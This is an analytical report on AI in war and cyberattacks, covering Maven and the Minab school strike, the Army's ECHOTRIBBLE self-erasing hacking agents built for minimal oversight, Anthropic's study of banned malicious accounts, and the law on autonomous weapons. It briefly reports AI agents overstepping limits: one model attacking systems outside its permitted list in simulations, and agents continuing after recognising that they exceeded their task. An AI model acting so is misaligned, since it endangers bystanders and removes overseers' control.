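The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) takes the figure from fact sheets and other military statements. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated it two days into the war in a briefing, which the Department of War published as *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*.

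One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleeping would have about 86 seconds for each. Fifty teams working in parallel would have 20 targets each and could spend 72 minutes on every one. They could also have started earlier, since Caine described months, and in some cases years, of planning for this set of targets. One reviewer working round the clock for the 30 days before the war would have had 43 minutes for each target.

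The 86-second figure therefore measures the pace of the attack, not the time anyone spent checking a target. Nobody outside the military can calculate the checking time without knowing how many people reviewed the targets and when. More teams also wouldn't help at a stage where the same few commanders have to approve every target. A commander who signs off on a hundred targets in a morning has to rely on the teams' summaries.

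The pace later slowed. Newsmax cites an estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, which would give our single reviewer about three to five minutes each. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), from the US command responsible for the region, puts the total at more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, or about 350 a day. But more time per target doesn't necessarily mean better checks, because planners had known about many of the first targets for years, while they may have found some later ones only days before the strike.

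Having years to prepare can also create problems, because a building may change its use after someone has put it on the list.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the death toll at 175 or more.

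The school had once been part of a naval base. Satellite images analysed by the Washington Post show that it had been walled off from the base since 2015 and had its own entrance by early 2016. Google Earth shows an outdoor play area there from 2017. But the building was on an American target list, and one person familiar with the strike said the military had identified it as a factory. Just Security notes that buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard stood in the same block and were lawful targets.

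Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the intelligence was old and that the government's demand for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise targets. They said the Pentagon had cut staff from the units that work on protecting civilians, and that those units never reviewed the site. They also blamed overreliance on AI.

Before the mistake, senior commanders had bypassed warnings in their databases that information about possible targets was badly out of date, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, an American television station. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". In a July letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the list for years after American intelligence had warned that it should come off.

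What the AI did wrong is much less clear. Maven may have suggested the school from an old record, or it may only have supplied coordinates for a target that people had chosen before Maven existed. A former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming that AI was responsible, and would have been surprised if the site wasn't already on a list. The investigators' term "overreliance" could also mean that staff trusted the software to have checked something it hadn't.

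The 86-second calculation is a poor explanation for this case. The missiles hit within roughly two hours of the first strikes, so commanders had almost certainly approved the target before the war began. A person with ten minutes and recent satellite images might have found the playground, and so might software, since the Pentagon created Maven to search images. The Minab strike is stronger evidence that a hurried command can ignore its own warnings than that the software invented a target.

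Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of old intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Pentagon's full report might settle what part the AI played. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that it had been almost complete for months. At the time, senior Pentagon officials planned to hold it back until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It was still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

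### Does the software spare civilians?

Better information could help protect civilians as well as kill soldiers. The Belfer Center describes systems that analyse people's movements, look for passing civilians and recognise the symbols on humanitarian sites. These systems can pause an attack if they find a risk to civilians or these sites. A system like this might have stopped the strike on Minab.

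Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get these features because they rarely ask for them. In his experience, civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies the existing process can make the same mistake faster.

In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where the US military introduced it in December 2017. Harm there increased afterwards. That doesn't prove Maven was the cause, since the military may have changed how often it attacked or what risks it accepted in the same period. The two explanations are hard to separate because the number of strikes Maven assisted remains classified.

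A correct detection can still lead to a bad decision. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi recounts that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm workers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim of civilian harm.

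Maven had correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, but it couldn't determine who was inside or why they were there. The detection gave the commander another possible target in the middle of a raid. Without it, the three men might have driven past unnoticed.

Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result. According to the Post, the military's AI tools also evaluate strikes. That could help only if the evaluation uses new information. If it relies on the same database as the target list, a school recorded as a factory could appear in the results as a destroyed factory.

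These reports don't show that people do better alone. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a threat and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Investigators later blamed an overwhelmed crew. To judge Maven fairly, researchers would need the rate of wrong strikes with and without it, in similar wars and under similar rules.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

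The US Army is trying to acquire hacking agents that can move through an enemy's network by themselves, identify targets and "neutralize" them. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that The Intercept obtained about this Army Cyber Command programme, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) explains that neutralising means disabling a target, temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. A document for contractors gives offensive missions as the main purpose.

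An operator could set triggers in advance that determine what the agents attack and where. The agents would navigate on their own, choose which machines to enter and copy themselves onto them. In a scenario the Army showed to companies in June, an agent starts on one laptop and makes copies for three other kinds of device on the same network. When finished, the agents should erase themselves, ideally before the victim notices them.

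According to the project's public page, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". Some of the networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the outside, so an agent inside one may be unable to ask for instructions. Drones are made autonomous for a similar reason, because jamming can cut them off from their pilots. But these agents would also avoid communicating even where they could, because each message might reveal them. An operator who hears almost nothing from an agent can't supervise it and may be unable to stop it, so the design would leave the person out of the loop.

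Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* places the programme in early prototyping, with an online event from 6 to 8 October to assess proposals. The French technology site KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE* reports that the Army examined 65 proposals, heard from five companies and selected one on 8 October for a future contract. There is no sign that anyone has used a finished tool.

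Army Cyber Command did not respond to Biddle's questions, including how it would prevent unintended damage. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, had spoken about the command's other AI agents a week before Biddle's article appeared. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes him as saying that all their work had a human in the loop. TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces* reports that he also said the Army had not "turned any agents loose to assume risk".

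Eubank was describing current practice, while the documents describe a tool the Army hopes to have, so his assurances don't contradict them. He also expects current practice to change. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* quotes him asking how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". He said that, so far, none of the agents had strayed. That is encouraging, but they had worked in a sandbox and on the Army's own network, with people checking what they did, so it is limited evidence of how agents would behave in an attack.

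Critics also worry about what an agent might damage on the way to its target. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, told The Intercept that an agent might hit its target but also damage an American water utility it passed through. An enemy may well have taken over the utility's computers to use as a base. The worry has some experimental support, since GPT-6 Astra attacked systems outside its permitted list in AISI's simulations.

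William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, compares the agents with a 19-year-old Marine. He argues that we trust the Marine with live ammunition partly because the Marine knows enough about the world to recognise things he probably shouldn't do, and that current public AI lacks that knowledge. Some of the agents at Hugging Face recognised that they were exceeding their task and continued anyway, which suggests an additional problem.

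Self-erasure would make accidents harder to investigate. If an agent damaged a hospital and then deleted itself, the hospital would lose the best evidence of who had attacked it. The Army's agents would also report as little as possible, so the Army might not know enough to apologise for an accident or to deny an attack by someone else.

The Army is also developing defensive agents, under a programme called Project Griffin, that would respond to intruders before a person had time to intervene. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the Army's existing monitoring system detects malicious activity with a success rate of about 90%. That figure doesn't show how often the system raises false alarms, which will matter more once agents act on them.

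### Programmes in other countries

The US Army looks for contractors partly in public, so there are public documents about its plans. Much of what outsiders know about Chinese and Russian hacking with agents comes instead from operations that a company caught, such as the two espionage campaigns that Anthropic attributed to groups linked with those states. People still chose the targets in both campaigns. Given this difference in evidence, it would be wrong to conclude that the United States is the only country planning agents with so much freedom, or even that it is ahead.

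Semafor reports that American models such as ChatGPT have greatly strengthened Iranian cyber operations. This could mean that Iranian hackers use AI to write better code and more convincing emails while making every important decision themselves, so the report isn't evidence of a programme like ECHOTRIBBLE.

China is investing heavily in military AI more generally. According to the Belfer Center, its armed forces adopted "intelligentization" as a goal in 2020, and Chinese law can require companies to cooperate with the security services. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations, and Transformer reports that China is also training autonomous drones and robots. These projects could eventually support autonomous attacks, but the simulation work is still far from putting an agent into combat.

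### What outsiders can't check

An investigator can't tell from a crater whether a pilot or the drone chose the target. Finding out would require the drone's log, and the explosion usually destroys the drone. The army that launched it may have a copy of the last video, but it has little reason to publish the failures. Its government may also want the enemy to believe that jamming no longer works.

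Targeting software leaves better records because its users work at computers in headquarters. A record of who opened a target's file, how long they spent on it and what they changed would be much better evidence of human control than a general promise. But those records are secret. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran.

CENTCOM's count of 13,000 targets struck can mislead, because it doesn't show how many were what the planners believed they were, or whether destroying them made any difference.

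### The case for more autonomy

Jamming is probably the best reason to give a drone some autonomy. Once a pilot has picked a tank, a drone that can complete the attack itself can carry out the pilot's decision even if the enemy jams the signal. This reason is weaker when the drone has to choose the tank, because there is no earlier human decision to carry out. It hardly applies to Maven, whose users can usually communicate with each other.

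Military officials also stress speed. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, the Army's senior officer for communications networks, said that the Army defends its network at human speed while its adversaries work at machine speed. This argument is persuasive for a network under attack or a missile seconds from impact, and it may also justify a quick decision about a mobile missile launcher that could drive away. It is less persuasive for buildings attacked at the start of the war with Iran, because buildings don't move and the United States chose when the war would begin. Surprise required its forces to attack many places at once, but it didn't require them to wait until the last minute to check those targets.

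Autonomy can also keep soldiers out of danger. The Belfer Center points out that uncrewed boats let the US Navy operate in contested waters without risking sailors or expensive ships. It also argues that cheap autonomous weapons make a state's threats more believable, because the state can use the weapons without mobilising a large force. That may deter an enemy, but a government that expects few casualties might also go to war more easily. The Belfer Center also warns that autonomous weapons create new ways for a conflict to escalate unintentionally.

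Greater precision would be valuable too, but people use the word to mean both hitting the selected point and selecting the right one. The missiles at Minab seem to have hit the points their user selected. Protecting civilians depends on selecting the right point, which requires the system or its user to understand what is there. Transformer compares autonomous weapons with Waymo's driverless cars, which needed millions of miles of driving data and still work only in carefully mapped places. A battlefield is harder to learn because enemies keep changing how they look and behave to fool the weapon.

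Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders have confused the pace and scale of strikes with military victory. By July, Cooper had reported that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to sources cited by Axios. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz.

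## Surveys and counts: how common the practice is and what people think of it

The cases so far don't show how many people let AI agents act in attacks. Counts and surveys cover far more attackers and victims, though in less detail. The best count is Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

For *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) summarised what each account had done, picked out the techniques, and matched them to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

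The most common use was malware development, with 560 of the accounts (67.3%) using Claude for it. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to the next inside a victim's network.

The most common use, having Claude write malware, isn't evidence of delegation, because a criminal who then runs the malware personally has given the model very little freedom to act. Guru and colleagues also found that 80% of the attackers misused Claude Code, which can run commands itself. But users can require it to get their approval first, so this finding doesn't show whether the attackers let it act on its own.

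### What changed over the year

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.

This is a large rise in risk, but the study didn't measure autonomy directly. An attacker could get a higher score by choosing a more important victim while still typing every request.

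Attackers used Claude more often to look up the user accounts on a system (up 8.9%) and to copy data out automatically (up 6.2%). They used it less often for developing tools (down 12%) and for phishing, or tricking people with fake messages (down 8.6%). So some attackers were probably moving from preparing attacks with Claude to carrying them out with it. The shift was modest, though, and most use was still in the early stages of an attack.

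The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), takes the fall in phishing to mean that attackers have moved on to more significant uses. Attackers may also have switched to other models, since even a fairly weak one can write a convincing email.

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. In principle, it could explain all of it. As an invented example, suppose there were always 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers, and Anthropic caught 200 of the low-risk ones in each half of the year. If it caught 100 of the higher-risk attackers in the first half and 250 in the second, their share of the banned accounts would rise from 33% to 56% without any attacker changing behaviour. The changes in technique suggest that detection doesn't explain the whole rise, but the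 study can't separate the effect of better detection from that of changes in attackers' behaviour.

### Does orchestration mark out the dangerous users?

Guru and colleagues argue that orchestration now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. They have good evidence that the two traditional signs, skill and number of techniques, work badly. An attacker's skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques correlated at 0.27 with the score. Squaring these figures shows that each sign accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

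Their evidence for orchestration comes mainly from one case, GTG-1002, the espionage campaign in which agents did most of the tactical work. It got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk attackers used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to software built for the campaign, which let Claude chain the stages of an attack together.

That is plausible, but GTG-1002 also had state backing and broke into government systems, both of which could raise its score. ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so the researchers couldn't count how many of the other 831 accounts used it or compare their scores. Among the techniques they could count, lateral movement was the best marker of a high-risk attacker. The 54 accounts that used it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, though part of that gap arises because the scoring gives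 lateral movement a heavy weight.

### Who is missing from the count

The study covers only Claude users whom Anthropic caught and whose accounts held enough detail to analyse. Mishcon de Reya points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched, so the data probably understates what the most capable attackers do.

The requirement for detail may have the opposite effect. Someone who asked two suspicious questions before losing the account probably left too little to analyse, so the 832 may be more active than the average person who misuses Claude. The study also has no data on attackers who don't use AI. The 67.3% is therefore a share of these accounts, not the share of all cybercriminals who write malware with AI.

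Counts of breaches avoid this problem because they start from the victims. Mishcon de Reya cites a report by the telecoms company Verizon in which attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. AI that finds flaws and writes attacks could have caused some of that rise. But companies may also have got better at protecting passwords, pushing attackers towards software flaws, and the breach figures alone can't show which happened.

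### Asking the victims

Semperis, which sells protection for login systems, surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries and eight industries. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reports that criminals used AI in attacks on 84% of the surveyed victims, while Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* gives 84% as the share of attacks. The two shares can differ because many companies suffer several attacks. If every company had five attacks and criminals used AI in one of the five, AI would have been used against 100% of victims but in 20% of attacks.

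Semperis also reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" ransomware attack. That is a share of all respondents, including those whose companies had no ransomware attack, and "AI-based" may be narrower than using AI "in some way". Still, the lower figure suggests that the result depends heavily on the definition.

It is also unclear how the victims would know that an attacker had used AI. A fluent phishing email could come from a model or from a criminal who writes well, and a careful attacker can delete clues such as the invented severity score that Google noticed. France's cybersecurity agency had not recognised AI in any attack, so it would be surprising if ordinary companies could recognise it in most, even though the survey covers more countries and a somewhat later period.

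Of the ransomware victims Semperis surveyed, 44% said the attackers had exploited their company's own AI agents or systems. Victims are probably in a better position to answer this question, because the exploitation happens on their own machines, where there may be records. The figure doesn't mean that AI let the attackers in. Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director who sits on Semperis' board, told CBS News that intruders use whatever tools they find, and that the original weakness is probably one the company had before it adopted AI.

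A second company, Proofpoint (2026), reports that 65% of organisations affected by ransomware said AI had made the attack more effective. CISO Community, a site for security managers, published a breakdown that matches this total, with 28% saying AI made the attack significantly more effective and 37% somewhat more effective. Only 9% had no evidence of AI use. To judge this well, a victim would need to know that the attacker used AI and how the attack would have gone without it. Both surveys are therefore better evidence of what security staff believe than of AI's role in attacks. The companies that ran them also sell protection against such attacks.

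The surveys wouldn't show how often an agent acted alone even if every victim were right, because using AI "in some way" covers anything from a chatbot's advice to an unattended attack. Inglis thinks that "we're already seeing autonomous attacks", including with ransomware. That is his own judgement, which may be right, but the 84% doesn't support it. In his example, a person without technical skills gets AI to write the code and attack a company, which could involve a great deal of human approval or almost none.

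### Incident databases

Incident databases collect reports of harm from many companies and countries in a common format. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs one. Its entries record the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the kind of task the AI was doing, which makes it easier to find cases that no single company would publish together.

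The database is less useful for counting attacks. One OECD entry, *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks*, covers stolen credentials, tampering with software suppliers and extortion across 2025 and 2026, so it represents an unknown number of attacks. An AI system wrote the entry's summary and its explanation of why the event counts as an incident, using press coverage of a Google threat report.

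An attack that no journalist writes about is unlikely to get an entry. The count may therefore miss victims that pay quietly, though it will almost certainly include a breach at a famous company. When AI attacks become a popular news topic, the number of entries can rise even if the number of attacks doesn't. Any exaggeration in the coverage also carries over to the label, because the system that reads the articles has no logs from the attacker to check whether an attack described as autonomous really was.

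### What people think of weapons that decide

Opinion polls don't depend on anyone recognising an attack, but their results depend heavily on the question asked. In February 2026, Public First polled people in five countries for the news outlet Politico. It asked whether their government should allow AI systems that make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, even if they were less transparent. According to a summary of Politico's report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, 33% of Germans said yes, compared with 26% in Britain, France, the United States and Canada. The share who wanted people to make these decisions ranged from 47% in Germany to 57% in Britain. A chart that Semafor published in June covers the same five countries and the same choice, so it probably comes from this poll.

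Politis' *Politico Poll* dates the interviews to 6–9 February, before the war with Iran began. TASS's *US, UK, French citizens see World War III coming* reports a sample of 2,000 people per country and a margin of error of about 2 points, so Germany's 7-point lead is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

ARI, an advocacy group that wants a minimum time for human decisions, commissioned a poll of 2,200 American adults a month later, in the first days of the war. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement. When asked whether AI weapons should ever decide by themselves to take a human life, 57% said no and 29% said yes. Since 75% and 29% add up to more than 100%, at least 4% of respondents wanted human judgement but would also sometimes let the weapon decide. They may have thought it was enough for a person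 to use judgement in setting the weapon's rules, which is roughly how some armed forces defend autonomous weapons.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found more acceptance. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from studying satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The system that destroys enemy units got the lowest rating in every country, but only in Britain did its average (3.89) fall below the scale's midpoint of 4.

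The wording probably explains much of the difference. Jungherr and colleagues described a "defense system" that destroys "enemy units", while ARI's question mentioned taking a human life. Jungherr's respondents also rated the system without having to choose between a machine and a person, so they could find an automatic defence fairly appropriate and still prefer a human to make the decision.

People's general view of AI predicted their support for the six uses better than their view of war did. Average support was 0.45 points higher for each extra point in how beneficial they thought AI was, but only 0.17 points higher for each extra point on a measure of willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to machines that make life-and-death decisions had almost no relation to average support, although it did predict lower support for the fully autonomous weapon.

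In a survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people who saw AI as risky supported military AI slightly more than others did, although the researchers had expected them to oppose it. One possible reason is that people who think AI is powerful don't want only the other side to have it. Similarly, Gallup found in 2025 that Americans' support for developing AI weapons depended on whether other countries developed them first. Both results fit the delegation game, but a survey taken at one moment can't show that fear of a rival caused the support.

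These polls leave out the countries with the most experience of such weapons. Jungherr and colleagues didn't survey Ukraine, Russia or Israel. Many respondents also know little about current practice. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) describes a September 2026 poll by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov in which only 8% of Americans had heard "a lot" about their military's use of AI in the war with Iran. Their opinions could change in either direction as they learn more.

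Governments may not follow public opinion. Britain was the most opposed country in both international surveys, yet Semafor reports that British defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that people always choose the targets.

### Whether automated threats frighten people

People can disapprove of an automated weapon and still take it seriously. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this in survey experiments with British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents considered a crisis in which Russia invades Estonia and makes a nuclear threat. Schwartz and Horowitz varied whether an automated launch system or people would carry out the threat, then compared how credible respondents found the threat and how willing they were to back down.

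They found that automation could increase both. This supports the argument that a state can make a threat more believable by giving up some of its power to call it off. Surveying members of Parliament makes the result more interesting than an ordinary opinion poll, because such a threat would aim to influence politicians.

The experiment still makes the threat easier to believe than a real one would be, because researchers can tell respondents that a launch system is automated, whereas a real government would have to convince a suspicious rival. Answering a questionnaire about Estonia is also very different from deciding whether to abandon an ally. A threat that works better in a survey isn't necessarily safer to make. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that automation raises the risk of nuclear war, and their respondents couldn't experience a false alarm.

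### The number nobody has

No survey or count yet measures the share of attacks in which an agent acted without approval. To calculate it, researchers would need a representative sample of attacks, including those without AI, and a record of what a person approved in each one. AI companies and victims each lack at least one of these.

Guru and colleagues are discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could cover orchestration and decisions that agents make themselves. Investigators could then all record such behaviour the same way, at least when they obtain the attacker's instructions. They would also need to agree on what counts as approval, since GTG-1002's operators gave some approvals after the agents had acted.

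The share of banned accounts that let an agent attack without approval could be higher or lower than the 6.5% that used Claude for lateral movement (moving from one machine to another). Some of those attackers may have approved every command, while others can let an agent attack thousands of websites without approval and without any lateral movement.

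## Rules and liability: how much an agent may do and who answers for it

Many of the rules for armed forces and AI companies depend on whether a person approved an attack, but outsiders often can't tell. No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. Armed forces that use them must still follow the general law of war, and criminals who use AI agents are subject to ordinary criminal law, but lawmakers wrote both for decisions made by people.

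### What the law of war requires

Three duties in the law of war matter most here. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means doing everything feasible to check a target and spare civilians, and calling off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't lawful.

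None of these duties expressly requires a human in the loop. A commander may use a weapon that picks its own targets if the commander can expect it to attack lawfully in the chosen place and period. Using a drone that attacks anything it recognises as a tank may be lawful in an empty desert. In a town, the drone may correctly recognise a tank parked outside a clinic, but someone still has to weigh the patients' lives against the value of destroying the tank. If the drone can't do that, the commander must do it before launch for every place the drone might search, which in practice means keeping it away from towns.

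The duty to call off an attack is hard to apply to agents like those the US Army wants for its ECHOTRIBBLE programme, which would work inside an enemy's network with almost no contact. If nobody is watching, nobody who could stop the agents will learn of a reason to do so. It seems more sensible to treat the choice of an agent that nobody can recall as a possible failure of precaution than to let a commander use the lack of contact as an excuse. Otherwise an army could escape the duty by building agents without an off switch.

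States also disagree about whether civilian data counts as property that the law protects. If it doesn't, an agent that wiped a city's land records without damaging any machine might not have carried out an "attack" in the legal sense.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including what they do with machines. Convicting a person of a war crime is harder than holding the state responsible, because prosecutors usually have to prove intent or knowledge. If an agent strikes a hospital that an officer expected it to spare, the officer may have broken no criminal law, even if the state owes compensation.

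### American and British policy

Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, requires them to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted by Transformer. It doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon or require a person to approve each target. A commander who chooses an area, a time and a type of target has arguably exercised judgment, even if the weapon makes every later choice. The 2023 edition also excludes cyber capabilities, so even this loose standard wouldn't cover ECHOTRIBBLE's agents.

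In June 2026, President Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that his memorandum also told the Secretary of War to update departmental policy. That order doesn't show that anyone has revised Directive 3000.09.

The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on the document, which describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would put the human on the loop instead of in it. The doctrine says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

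The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That reply describes current practice, so it is compatible with the doctrine's new chapter, which is about the future, but it offers little reassurance about what the Pentagon will allow in five years.

Some American politicians want firmer limits. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and soldiers' skills, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Congress has not passed either. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced in September that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

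British defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that people always choose the targets. Commanders would still have to follow the law of war, but they would lose a rule that is fairly easy to train for and to investigate. If something went wrong, a commander could say they had predicted that the weapon would behave lawfully across the whole area, which is much easier to defend than a breach of the rule.

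### The Geneva conference

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

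The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend what legal status it should have. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as saying that a binding treaty is "still open". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest.

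The mandate gives the experts a document to produce and a deadline, so it goes further than another round of general discussion. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block the result. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports, citing diplomats, that Russia's procedural objections had already led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that activists also accused the United States of blocking stronger language.

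The supporters could negotiate outside the convention, and some observers want governments to prepare for such talks. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for an instrument. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions got treaties outside the convention, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either one. They might also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty then wouldn't bind the countries most likely to build such weapons in large numbers, but it could still make the weapons less respectable and harder to export.

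Even a strong treaty would probably leave out most hacking agents, because the talks concern lethal weapons. An agent that shut down a city's electricity could kill people without fitting a definition written for drones and missiles.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC what they had agreed about "SI", or super intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

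Bessent's three statements would allow different things. A drone that chooses between two trucks is making a military decision, so the first statement would require a person to be involved. The second would require this only if attacking a truck counts as a major action. Under the third, one general could order the start of a campaign and leave software to select the next 13,000 targets. Bessent didn't explain whether being "involved" means approving an action or only watching it.

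It is unclear whether the agreement exists in writing. Bessent didn't quote a text, and Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* notes that his statement left open whether the two sides had a written mechanism. Trump said only that they would adopt some "joint guardrails", and the White House had not answered a request for details when Frudd's article appeared. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

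The earlier American pledge with China was narrower but better documented. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* takes that wording from a White House statement and reports that the official Chinese summary echoed it. The 2026 understanding extends the idea to conventional war, where armed forces have far more reason to delegate than they do for a single nuclear launch decision, because an air force may have to make hundreds of targeting decisions a day.

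The nuclear pledge also has a gap, because it covers the decision to use the weapons but not the software used to detect an attack. A president could keep full control of the launch order and still give it because of a software error.

Bessent said the understanding wouldn't slow the competition between the two countries. He also claimed that all AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, which is wrong, since many of the attackers Anthropic caught were using Claude.

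### The Pentagon and Anthropic

AI companies can restrict military use of their models through contracts and training. Anthropic says in a court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy and six months later demanded access for "all lawful uses". The company offered to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The talks failed, and in early March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries. The designation stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

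The Pentagon argues that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that private suppliers shouldn't dictate military operations. There is a good case for this, because voters can remove a government but not a company's directors, and a commander needs to know that software will carry out orders during a battle. The position also fits the Pentagon's new doctrine. The department expects to need fully autonomous systems, so it has a reason to reject a permanent ban on them, even if it has none today.

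Anthropic's objection is mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that fully autonomous weapons may be critical for national defence but that current AI isn't reliable enough to run them, and the company offered to help the Pentagon improve its reliability. He accepts that the military should make operational decisions. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he describes the two exceptions as limits on "high-level usage areas". Distinguishing such limits from operational decisions is reasonable when both sides know the limits in advance, although a commander who needs a forbidden use would experience the limit as a veto.

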